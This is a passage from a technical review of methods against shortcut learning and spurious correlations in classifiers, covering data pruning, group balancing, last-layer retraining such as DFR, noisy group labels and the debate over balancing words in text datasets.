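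A network can classify an easy example by its core feature, so also using the shortcut would barely lower the loss. For a hard example, the shortcut may be the easiest way to lower the loss. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' theory of memorisation. In the earlier worked example, after 8,000 of the 9,000 majority examples were deleted at random, a model that uses the core feature had to memorise about 320 examples. It would have to memorise only 160 if the deletions were instead limited to the 1,440 majority examples with a misleading core feature. In principle, then, targeted deletion can reduce memorisation further with less than a fifth as many deletions, if some score can identify the right examples.

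Mulchandani and Kim tested this on 10,000 CelebA photographs of 5,000 women without glasses and 5,000 men, half of them with glasses. A model trained to recognise gender on these pictures tends to mistake women with glasses for men. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, with no significant drop in overall test accuracy. Those 250 pictures were 2.5% of the training set, although the paper's main text gives 1%. Deleting the easiest 97% of the men with glasses didn't help, so the remaining 75 pictures were enough to teach the shortcut.

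This procedure requires knowing who wears glasses. When the spurious feature is unknown, Mulchandani and Kim delete the same share of the hardest examples from every class. This also worked on the glasses data, and on a subset of ImageNet where a network mistook dog sleds for skis because both appear in snow. In these datasets, examples with the spurious feature were about as common among the hard examples as among the easy ones, so deleting the hardest examples from every class also removed the harmful ones.

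The same approach would backfire on Waterbirds, where the hardest pictures come disproportionately from the minority groups. When the shortcut is this strong, the method uses group labels to delete the hardest examples from the majority groups only. On Waterbirds, it also balances the classes.

| Dataset | Average accuracy on the training mix, ERM → pruned | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → pruned |
|---|---|---|
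| Waterbirds | 98.1% → 92.5% | 74.8% → 90.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% → 81.1% | 65.9% → 75.9% |

The loss of 5.6 points on Waterbirds is larger than the 3.8 points that group DRO lost there in Li and colleagues' results. Mulchandani and Kim also deleted many examples. On Waterbirds they tried pruning 25%, 50% and 75% before equalising the classes. If these percentages refer to the majority groups, even the mildest setting leaves only about 850 pictures per class and discards nearly two thirds of the training set. The glasses data support their claim well that a handful of deletions is enough, without a real loss of accuracy, but the standard benchmarks do not.

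### Hard examples can be harmful or essential

Most pruning research aims instead to save computing time. It often treats easy examples as redundant and keeps the hardest ones, the opposite of what Mulchandani and Kim recommend for a weak shortcut. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on ten datasets with known shortcuts in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. A coreset is the small part of a training set that a pruning method keeps. The table shows worst-group accuracy on some of these datasets when the researchers used the EL2N score to choose 40% of the data, with equal numbers from each class as far as possible.

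| Dataset | Hardest kept | Random choice | Easiest kept | Random choice, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 58.2% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 78.5% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA | 38.3% | 58.9% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| MultiNLI | 46.0% | 60.5% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.0% | 77.4% | 43.2% | 72.0% |

Keeping the easiest examples did worse than keeping random ones on nine of the ten datasets, because easy examples mostly follow the shortcut. Keeping the hardest examples did better than keeping random ones on six datasets, including Waterbirds, but much worse on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the three standard benchmarks with weak shortcuts.

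CelebA is the only dataset where keeping the easiest examples worked best, and the class balancing probably explains why. A balanced 40% subset would need about 32,600 pictures of blond people, but CelebA has only 24,267, so any selection rule would keep all of them, including every blond man. The rule would only affect which of the other pictures are kept, and keeping the easiest removes people with lightish hair who are labelled "not blond". A model trained on the remaining pictures will predict blond hair more readily, which improves its accuracy on blond men.

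Keeping the hardest examples also fails when the subset is very small, even though the shortcut is weakest in such subsets. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group and varied only the choice within groups. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of cars, the hardest examples gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy compared with random ones. With the group sizes fixed, one subset can be harder than another only because more of its pictures are unclear, unusual or wrongly labelled, not because fewer of them contain the shortcut.

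An example can therefore be hard because the shortcut fails or because its core feature is unclear, and the two call for different treatment.

| | Clear core feature | Unclear core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut holds | A gull in full view on water: easy, and does little harm | A half-hidden gull on water: teaches the model to use the background |
| Shortcut fails | A gull in full view in a forest: hard, and teaches the model to use the bird | A half-hidden gull in a forest: hardest of all, and of little use in a small training set |

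An example can score high on EL2N and similar measures because the shortcut fails on it or because its core feature is unclear. If the shortcut is strong, the first reason is usually the main one, so it makes sense to keep hard examples or repeat them, as JTT does. Deleting hard examples makes more sense if the shortcut is weak, because then most of them have an unclear core feature. Someone who doesn't know how strong the shortcut is can't tell from the score alone whether to keep or delete hard examples. Labelling the groups of a small sample of the hardest examples would help with that decision.

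Some pruning methods avoid the problem by scoring pictures in other ways. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that scores based on how far a picture's features are from those of a typical picture were almost unrelated to the picture's group on the more realistic datasets. Pruning by such scores leaves the shortcut about as strong as before, so it is less risky but doesn't remove the bias.

### Pruning to save computing time can erase whole classes

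*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that pruning can also hurt hard classes, even in datasets without an added shortcut. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which the model's confidence varied most during training. It had some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. But when it kept only 10% of the photographs, it removed every example of some classes.

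Their own method, DRoP, deletes at random within each class but keeps more of the classes that a preliminary model finds difficult. If $r_k$ is that model's validation accuracy on class $k$ and $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep, the share to keep of class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the preliminary model's overall error rate, with each class weighted by its size. A class with a 60% error rate keeps three times the share of a class with a 20% error rate. If the formula asks for more than all of a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and shares out the surplus among the others.

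The next table shows the results of keeping half of CIFAR-100. GraNd is a score similar to EL2N, and the test set has the same number of examples from each class.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Half, random | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Half, DRoP class sizes, random within classes | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Half, DRoP class sizes, hardest by GraNd within classes | 55.9% | 30.1% |

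DRoP lost 6.3 points of average accuracy, 5.2 of them from halving the data. The unequal class sizes accounted for the other 1.1 points and raised worst-class accuracy by 15. As in the experiment with fixed group sizes, choosing the hardest examples did much worse than choosing at random.

DRoP also shows that equal sizes are not always the best target. In a simple model with two bell curves, the error rates on both classes are equal when the class sizes are in proportion to their spreads:

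$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

Suppose the centres are 2 apart and the spreads are 0.5 and 1. With equal class sizes, the errors are 4.8% and 12.1% respectively. With twice as many examples of the more spread-out class, both errors are 9.1%. The mean error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%.

On Waterbirds, Vysogorets and colleagues set these quotas for groups instead of classes, which requires group labels. Worst-group accuracy improved substantially, but average accuracy on the training mix fell sharply when they kept 40% of the data or less, because they deleted mostly majority-group examples and the majority groups dominate that average.

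### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

Two scores might distinguish the two kinds of hard examples even if one can't. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train one model to learn the shortcut and another to learn what the shortcut can't explain, both without needing group labels.

The first model trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, it gives every example a new weight,

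$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right).$$

An example with no loss has a weight of 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has 0.05. Training therefore emphasizes whatever the model already fits well, which is usually the shortcut.

The second model trains on the loss

$$\ell\bigl(y_i,\; f_c(x_i) + \log f_s(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $f_s$ gives the first model's class probabilities and $f_c$ the second model's raw scores. Because the first model's answer is already part of the sum, the second model gains little by learning the background again. It can lower the loss most on examples that the first model gets wrong.

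Each example's shortcut difficulty is its mean loss under the first model, and its core difficulty is its mean loss under the second. Fazla and Hashemi checked the shortcut difficulty scores on Waterbirds, where they could separate the birds from the backgrounds. The scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the losses of a model trained on backgrounds alone and 0.57 to those of a model trained on birds alone, so they separate shortcut difficulty from core difficulty well but not completely.

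To choose a subset, they divide the training set into two clusters by how each example's loss changed while the first model trained. The high-loss cluster should contain most of the minority examples, and they keep the whole cluster if there is room. They fill the remaining places from the other cluster. If the subset is less than 40% of the data, they take examples evenly from all levels of core difficulty. If it is larger, they take only those with the lowest core difficulty.

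The table compares their subsets of Waterbirds with two alternatives. One keeps pictures from the real minority groups first and fills the remaining places with random majority pictures, which requires group labels. The other keeps the hardest pictures, as measured by EL2N. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. The ERM average of 98% indicates that the averages use the skewed training mix.

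| Share kept | Two separate scores | Real minority first, then random | Hardest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8 / 91.9 | 93.7 / 92.7 | 89.5 / 88.1 |
| 20% | 96.7 / 90.6 | 97.0 / 87.5 | 98.1 / 89.6 |
| 40% | 92.6 / 88.6 | 98.0 / 86.6 | 98.4 / 85.3 |
| 60% | 95.1 / 83.5 | 97.9 / 83.5 | 98.3 / 76.4 |
| 80% | 96.9 / 83.7 | 97.9 / 81.5 | 98.1 / 81.1 |
| 100% | 98.0 / 81.2 | 98.0 / 81.2 | 98.0 / 81.2 |

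Fazla and Hashemi emphasise the result with 10% of the data, but this is a poor example of removing fewer pictures, because it leaves only 480, compared with 224 after full group subsampling, and average accuracy falls by 5.1 points. Choosing the majority pictures at random did slightly better than the method's choice. At this size, the gain therefore seems to come from the share of minority pictures, which make up half of the subset if the method finds them all, and not from which majority pictures are kept.

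The 20% subset is a much better tradeoff, since worst-group accuracy rises by 9.4 points and average accuracy falls by only 1.3. If all 240 minority pictures are in this subset, they make up a quarter of it, so the groups are only partly balanced.

At 40%, the method starts to leave out majority pictures with an unclear core feature, and average accuracy drops to 92.6%. Leaving out random majority pictures instead keeps it at 98.0%, with worst-group accuracy only two points lower. At 60%, leaving out the difficult pictures lowers average accuracy by almost three points and does not improve worst-group accuracy. The loss of difficult pictures may also explain the large drop that Mulchandani and Kim found on Waterbirds. A half-hidden gull on water may reinforce the shortcut, but it also helps the model classify other half-hidden gulls, most of which are also on water.

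The best evidence that pruning need not reduce accuracy comes from a baseline that kept the hardest 20% of Waterbirds pictures, ranked by EL2N. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.6%, and average accuracy stayed at 98.1%. The same rule did poorly on other datasets. With 10% of the data, its worst-group accuracy was 35% on MetaShift and 29% on UrbanCars, compared with 79% and 84% for Fazla and Hashemi's method. If group labels are available, pruning Waterbirds may be unnecessary. Group loss weighting on the full training set, with strong weight decay, scored 98.2% on average and 90.0% on the worst group.

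Their results on other datasets provide little evidence of how much accuracy is lost on skewed data. In UrbanCars, for example, 95% of the training pictures follow the correlation, but ERM averaged only 83% accuracy on the test set. This low average suggests that minority pictures make up a far larger share of the test set than of the training set.

Training on a small subset doesn't save computing time here either. The two scores require 1.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run, and the final model then takes as many steps as it would with the full dataset. On Waterbirds, it goes through its 480 pictures 3,000 times. D3M needs even more computation, since it averages over 100 training runs. The subset saves computation only if someone reuses it for shorter runs. It does seem reusable, since networks of three other designs gained 8 to 16 points of worst-group accuracy on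 Waterbirds when they trained on the same 10%.

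## Can a model learn from all the data and be balanced only at the end?

Subsampling and pruning delete examples before the final network can learn from them. The alternative is to train the whole network on the skewed data, then refit only its last layer on balanced data. This avoids much of the accuracy loss that comes from having too few examples, but not the loss that comes from giving up the shortcut or from treating a rare class as if it were common.

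### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

A classification network usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features (2,048 in a ResNet-50), and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only those weights.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data. This needs no group labels.
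2. Freeze every layer except the last and compute the features $z_i$ of each example in a validation set with group labels.
3. Keep all of the smallest validation group and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others. In CelebA this gives 182 pictures per group, or 728 in all.
4. Rescale the features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a new last layer to this balanced subset $B_k$ by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights:

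$$\hat w^{(k)} = \arg\min_w \sum_{i \in B_k} \ell(y_i,\, w \cdot z_i) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

Only $\lambda$ needs tuning. The last layer is fitted on half of the validation set, $\lambda$ is chosen on the other half, and the last layer is then refitted on both halves.

Because the last layer is linear, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores of ten separate models. Ten draws from CelebA include about 1,650 different women who are not blond, compared with 182 in a single draw. There are still only 182 blond men, but the result depends less on which other pictures were drawn. A single model reached 85% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and an average of three reached 88.6%. Averaging more than three improved accuracy little.

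The penalty matters because the balanced subset is small. The Waterbirds subset has 532 pictures for 2,048 features, which means many weightings of those features fit it perfectly. The penalty sets most weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

### Why changing one layer can be enough

The method can work only if the network has learned the core feature despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing a network trained on Waterbirds on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also found that the network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up, a new last layer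 can shrink the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

Waterbirds is weak evidence that networks learn the core feature from skewed data, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet. Refitting the last layer on ImageNet features, without training those features on Waterbirds, gave 88.7%. A small network trained from scratch on coloured digits is a better test. When colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training pictures, ERM had 0% accuracy on its worst group, but refitting the last layer raised this to 80.4%. Training without the correlation gave 94.5%, so the network trained on skewed data had learned the shapes of the digits well, though not perfectly.

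*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. ERM's features were about as good as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. This suggests that much of group DRO's benefit comes from how it trains the last layer.

### Held-out examples work better than reused ones

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training data. In another variant, they left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to refit the last layer. Each cell shows average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, followed by worst-group accuracy.

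| Dataset | ERM | DFR, held-out data | DFR, reused training data | DFR, minority used only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 / 74.9 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 97.0 / 90.2 | 94.3 / 89.9 |
| CelebA | 95.3 / 46.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 90.6 / 80.7 | 91.6 / 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 65.9 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 82.5 / 71.5 | 82.2 / 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 / 55.6 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 92.0 / 58.0 | 85.9 / 66.5 |

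Reused data gave lower worst-group accuracy than held-out data on all four datasets, and on CivilComments it hardly helped. The likely reason is that the network had memorised minority examples during training, which made their features differ from those of new examples in the same group. The last layer then learned from unrepresentative features. Feature plots for Waterbirds showed this difference in the minority groups.

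The last column supports this explanation. Worst-group accuracy reached 89.0% when the network first trained on CelebA's 1,387 blond men in the last stage, compared with 80.7% when it had already trained on them earlier. Someone without a separate validation set can therefore hold back part of the minority data for the last stage.

Reusing data gave the better trade-off on Waterbirds, where it lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 3.9 and worst-group accuracy was only 2.7 points lower. That version also tuned the class weights, which may have helped.

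### How many group labels does the last layer need?

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, started from a group-balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class, which kept the classes equal and the total size unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
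|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

On CivilComments, class balance alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. On CelebA it accounts for over a third, since 2.5% of the worst group is only about two blond men. Retraining with 23 blond men achieved three quarters of the full gain. Finding that many would mean recording gender for roughly 390 validation pictures of blond people. Waterbirds needs far more minority examples, because without them the shortcut is almost at full strength in the retraining set.

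The paper states that the first quarter of the worst-group data brings 67% of the gain on average, but its detailed figures average 56%. Neither average is very informative because the total gain on MultiNLI is less than one point.

Retraining on a held-out set with balanced classes but no group labels reached, on average, 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy. That is only 9 points more than class-balanced ERM without any retraining, which reached 85%. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining scored 73.7% and DFR 87.0%.

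LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch" from training a network on 95% of the training data and refitting its last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both stages. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It didn't change on Waterbirds and fell by three points on MultiNLI. The gains were puzzling because the 5% contained the same shortcut as the rest.

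Hill and colleagues found that retraining mostly repaired damage from the baseline's class oversampling, which can collapse late in training on exactly those two datasets. When they balanced neither stage, retraining never clearly beat ERM.

They had first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point dominated by the majority, so that retraining on fresh examples might give a fairer boundary. But this squeezing didn't occur within the usual number of epochs. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the two stages. Retraining helped substantially only when the second set was better balanced than the first, and it hurt when the second set was worse balanced. On CivilComments, retraining gave almost the same result as training the whole network at the second set's ratio.

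Several methods therefore try to make the retraining set more balanced without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting balances the classes and gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct class. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose correct class gets a probability of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class that gets 90%.

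SELF, from LaBonte and colleagues, picks the held-out examples on which the final network and an early-stopped copy disagree most. It needs class labels for at most 500 of these, and fine-tunes the last layer on them. It reached 83.9% on CelebA, although blond men made up only 2% of the chosen pictures. Group balance may therefore not be the only thing that matters, but choosing pictures at random averaged 80.2%, with large swings between runs. Much of SELF's gain seems to come from fine-tuning the last layer's existing weights instead of retraining them from scratch. SELF also uses some group labels to tune hyperparameters, though 1% of the usual number was enough.

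### Does it reduce the loss of accuracy?

DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. Once the features of 1.2 million images are stored, refitting the last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor. DFR also tolerates poor tuning of the network. It raised one Waterbirds model's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

DFR's effect on average accuracy depends on why balancing lowers that accuracy. On MultiNLI, balancing lowers it mainly by discarding data. Jain and colleagues found that full group subsampling there lowered the mean of the group accuracies by 7.3 points. DFR lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points and raised worst-group accuracy by nearly nine. The two averages weight the groups differently, but a gap this large probably reflects the benefit of learning features from all the data.

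On CelebA and CivilComments, DFR still lowers average accuracy by four to five points. LaBonte and colleagues report that average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.0% to 87.5% with DFR and to 87.1% with class balancing alone, so most of the loss there comes from the changed class frequencies, as with other kinds of balancing.

The loss on CelebA is partly avoidable. In the same experiments, DFR lowered the average by only 1.8 points, from 94.4% to 92.6%, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.0%. That version drew balanced batches from half the validation set instead of cutting it to 728 pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues' own figure is uncertain because another table in their paper gives an average of 89.6% instead of 91.3% for the same worst-group result.

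Few papers report average accuracy for both DFR and full subsampling. On CelebA, the subsampled network of Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had 88.9% average accuracy and 84.9% on the worst group, 2.4 and 3.4 points below DFR. Pretraining could explain the difference, because DFR on a network without ImageNet pretraining had 87.6% average accuracy and 85.0% on the worst group. Hill and colleagues plotted average accuracy during training and found that subsampling did worse than other ways of balancing because it had too little data, while last-layer retraining stayed close to ERM. They give no exact figures for the gap.

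A more controlled comparison covers only worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation data, without the skewed training set. It scored 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, or 3.6 and 3.9 points below DFR. Training on the skewed data therefore helped, but on these two datasets a few hundred balanced pictures were enough to reach most of DFR's worst-group accuracy.

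### When the features are not good enough

A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers never extracted. Without ImageNet pretraining, a Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and DFR raised it only to 53.9%. The network had trained on fewer than 5,000 pictures, which wasn't enough to learn what a bird looks like. CelebA, with 162,770 pictures, didn't have this problem.

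Refitting the last layer may not fully correct a model's bias, even when its features are good. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Refitting also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%, although mixing in normal images limited the drop to 1.5 points.

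*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found only modest gains from DFR in most of its tests. It suggests that the bias is sometimes too deep in the network for retraining the last layer to remove. But it retrained on data the network had already fitted, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. DFR did well on the one dataset with 93 retraining examples per group. These results reflect the need for enough fresh data as much as the limits of the last layer.

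Other methods use more than the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) selects useful features from every layer. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also retrains the step that combines features from different parts of a picture, so the model can give less weight to the background. It beat DFR on every architecture tested, but only matched it when the core and spurious features occupied the same place. Retraining more layers can lower accuracy because the balanced set is small. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers instead of the last layer alone, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 83.0%.

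Most of this evidence comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are old models. Small corrections can also help larger pretrained models. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adjusted less than 0.01% of the parameters of image-text models such as CLIP. It inferred the groups by removing class information from the features, which pushes a helper model towards the shortcut. On five benchmarks, it improved on the best earlier worst-group results from methods that train without group labels.

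### Small or mislabelled balancing sets

With few examples, the result depends heavily on how the last layer is fitted. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a penalty on squared weights favours features that vary a lot. If $v_j$ measures how much the classifier relies on direction $j$ of the features, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction, the penalty is proportional to

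$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

If the background varies 25 times as much as the bird, the penalty for using it is therefore 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. DFR's rescaling does only part of this because it leaves the features correlated. Whitening needs no group labels, and Holstege and colleagues found that adding it to DFR can improve the results.

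The choice between deleting and weighting data has a less consistent effect. Stromberg and colleagues favour weighting for last-layer retraining on theoretical grounds, and in their tests on real images the best weight on the rare class grew as the retraining set shrank. LaBonte and colleagues found balanced sampling one to three points better than subsampling on three benchmarks, but about a point worse on CelebA, where Hill and colleagues also found subsampling best.

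Wrong group labels do more damage than their number suggests. Suppose 5% of each class belongs to the minority and annotators get the attribute wrong in a share $p$ of cases, at random. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* gives a formula for the true minority share after balancing by these labels. For this example it becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.05(1-p)}{0.05(1-p)+0.95p} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.05p}{0.05p+0.95(1-p)}.$$

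| Wrong group labels | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

When 5% of the group labels are wrong, half of the examples labelled as minority come from the majority, because the majority is so much larger. The paper proves that in a simple model, for both subsampling and loss weighting, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly to ERM's level as the error rate approaches 50%.

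Its own method ignores the group labels. It fits a heavily penalised linear model to the skewed features, treats the misclassified examples as the minority, and gives them more weight when refitting the last layer. On several datasets, the method beat those that relied on group labels even when only 5% of those labels were wrong. It still needs a small, correctly labelled set for tuning.

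## When do equal group sizes leave the shortcut in place?

Group balancing guarantees only that the recorded attribute no longer predicts the label by itself in the training set. A second attribute may predict the label as well as the recorded one did, other features may act as proxies for the recorded one, and in some datasets deleting examples creates a new correlation.

### Several shortcuts at once

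Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples in two equal classes, and several yes-or-no attributes that each disagree with the label 5% of the time, independently of one another. Balancing $k$ attributes means equalising $2^{k+1}$ groups. In the smallest groups, all $k$ attributes disagree with the label, so the number of examples kept is

$$2^{k+1} \times 50{,}000 \times 0.05^k = 100{,}000 \times 0.1^k.$$

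| Attributes balanced | Groups | Size of smallest group | Kept, all groups equal | Kept, classes equal within each combination of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 16 | about 6 | 100 | 1,450 |

Each further attribute costs nine tenths of the remaining data, and with four attributes the smallest groups would probably be empty.

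Equal group sizes are stricter than necessary. The attributes stop predicting the label once every combination of their values has equal numbers of examples from both classes, even if some combinations are far more common than others. With two attributes, balancing the classes this way keeps all the examples that full balancing would, plus 9,000 more, because the classes are already equal in size wherever the two attributes are associated with different classes. It still requires labels for every attribute.

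Balancing only one attribute can make a model depend more on another. Suppose two attributes each match the label 95% of the time and a core feature matches it 90% of the time, again with independent errors. The best rule on the original data is to follow the majority of the three features. When the second attribute is wrong, this rule is still right 85.5% of the time, because the first attribute and the core feature are usually both right. After balancing, the first attribute carries no information about the label, so the best rule follows the second attribute whenever it disagrees with the core feature, and is wrong every time the second attribute is wrong. When the first attribute is wrong, accuracy rises from 85.5% to 95%, so balancing would look successful in a test that tracks only that attribute.

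*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that mitigating one shortcut made trained networks rely more on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the other shortcut may be one nobody knows about. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), there is still no theory of when this happens.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image as a shortcut. When the strip was the only shortcut, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% on test images where the strip was unrelated to the digit. When they added a second shortcut, a green cross in the top left or top right, and balanced only the strip, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. They didn't train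 on unbalanced data with both shortcuts, so the experiment shows that the cross still misled the network after balancing, but not that balancing made the problem worse.

### When every word is a potential shortcut

Text has thousands of attributes, since any word may be more common with one label than another. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Their condition, for every word $i$ and every label $y$, is

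$$P(Y = y \mid \text{word } i \text{ is present}) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}.$$

Real datasets violate this condition because people write and choose the examples. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator who draws examples from an unbiased source but rejects a share $r$ of those that combine a certain word with a negative label. With two labels, the share of positive examples among those containing the word becomes $1/(2-r)$. If $r$ is 10%, that share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 52.6% but makes it easier to detect. If $\hat p$ is the observed share among $n$ occurrences, the test statistic is

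$$z = (2\hat p - 1)\sqrt{n}.$$

For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the strict test requires a $z$ of about 5. A word with this bias reaches a $z$ of 1.7 after 1,000 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000.

On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, the test found a very large number of words with a detectable link to a label, including ones as ordinary as "for" and "to". Models pick up these links. Given one word as input, a language model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 points more probability for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. The effect may be different in full sentences, since one-word inputs are unnatural. Still, group balancing on MultiNLI addresses only four negation words, and there are probably many others like them.

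Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words still leaves shortcuts in place. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. The words are balanced, since each appears once with each label. But a model can fit the set by memorising pairs of words, and it will then misread "not very good", which contains "very good". They add that balancing the pairs too would require adding "very good" with a negative label, and that continuing this with longer phrases would leave nothing to learn.

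The example proves that balancing single words is not enough. Gardner and colleagues concede something similar when they call it somewhat arbitrary to use words as the simple features. The argument about too much balancing is weaker, because all signal disappears only if someone balances word combinations as long as the texts themselves, which nobody proposes. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a good middle ground exists.

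They also describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out easy examples and larger models then find subtler patterns. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, a common-sense test built by such filtering, and from 79% to 90% on the similar WinoGrande. These gains are consistent with an arms race, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that full balancing deletes useful knowledge. Someone who asks who the US president is, without naming a year or a television series, wants the current one. A model trained on data with every such default balanced away would learn not to have any. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that a review classifier should exploit "amazing", but they object to counting this as understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky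 make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree a model should not fall back on. For a classifier that will see ordinary reviews, balancing away "amazing" reduces accuracy, just as giving up any other shortcut that is usually right would.

Partial balancing reduces the problem. Gardner and colleagues examined the quarter of SNLI on which a model had been least consistent during training. This subset had far fewer word-label links than a random sample of the same size, and earlier work had found that models trained on it generalised better. Schwartz and Stanovsky also acknowledge such gains.

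Another option is to edit examples instead of deleting them. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, edited examples have no word-label links if the edits change the label about half the time. Most of the links disappeared in a set of yes-or-no questions where edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, but they remained in a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label. The edited reviews could still be useful alongside the originals, because any word the editor left in place would then appear equally often with both labels.

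Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three alternatives to balancing, none of which clearly avoids the problem:

- **Richer contexts.** They would add texts with negation, sarcasm and metaphor. But a negative review that calls a film "not amazing" also weakens the link between "amazing" and the positive label, so this is partly balancing by another route.
- **Abstaining.** They want models to decline or ask for more information when the input is ambiguous. Their own example shows how hard this is. A reviewer writes that a film was, to their great surprise, different from what they had expected, and a standard sentiment model calls this positive with 99.99% confidence. A rule that abstains when confidence is low would not have helped.
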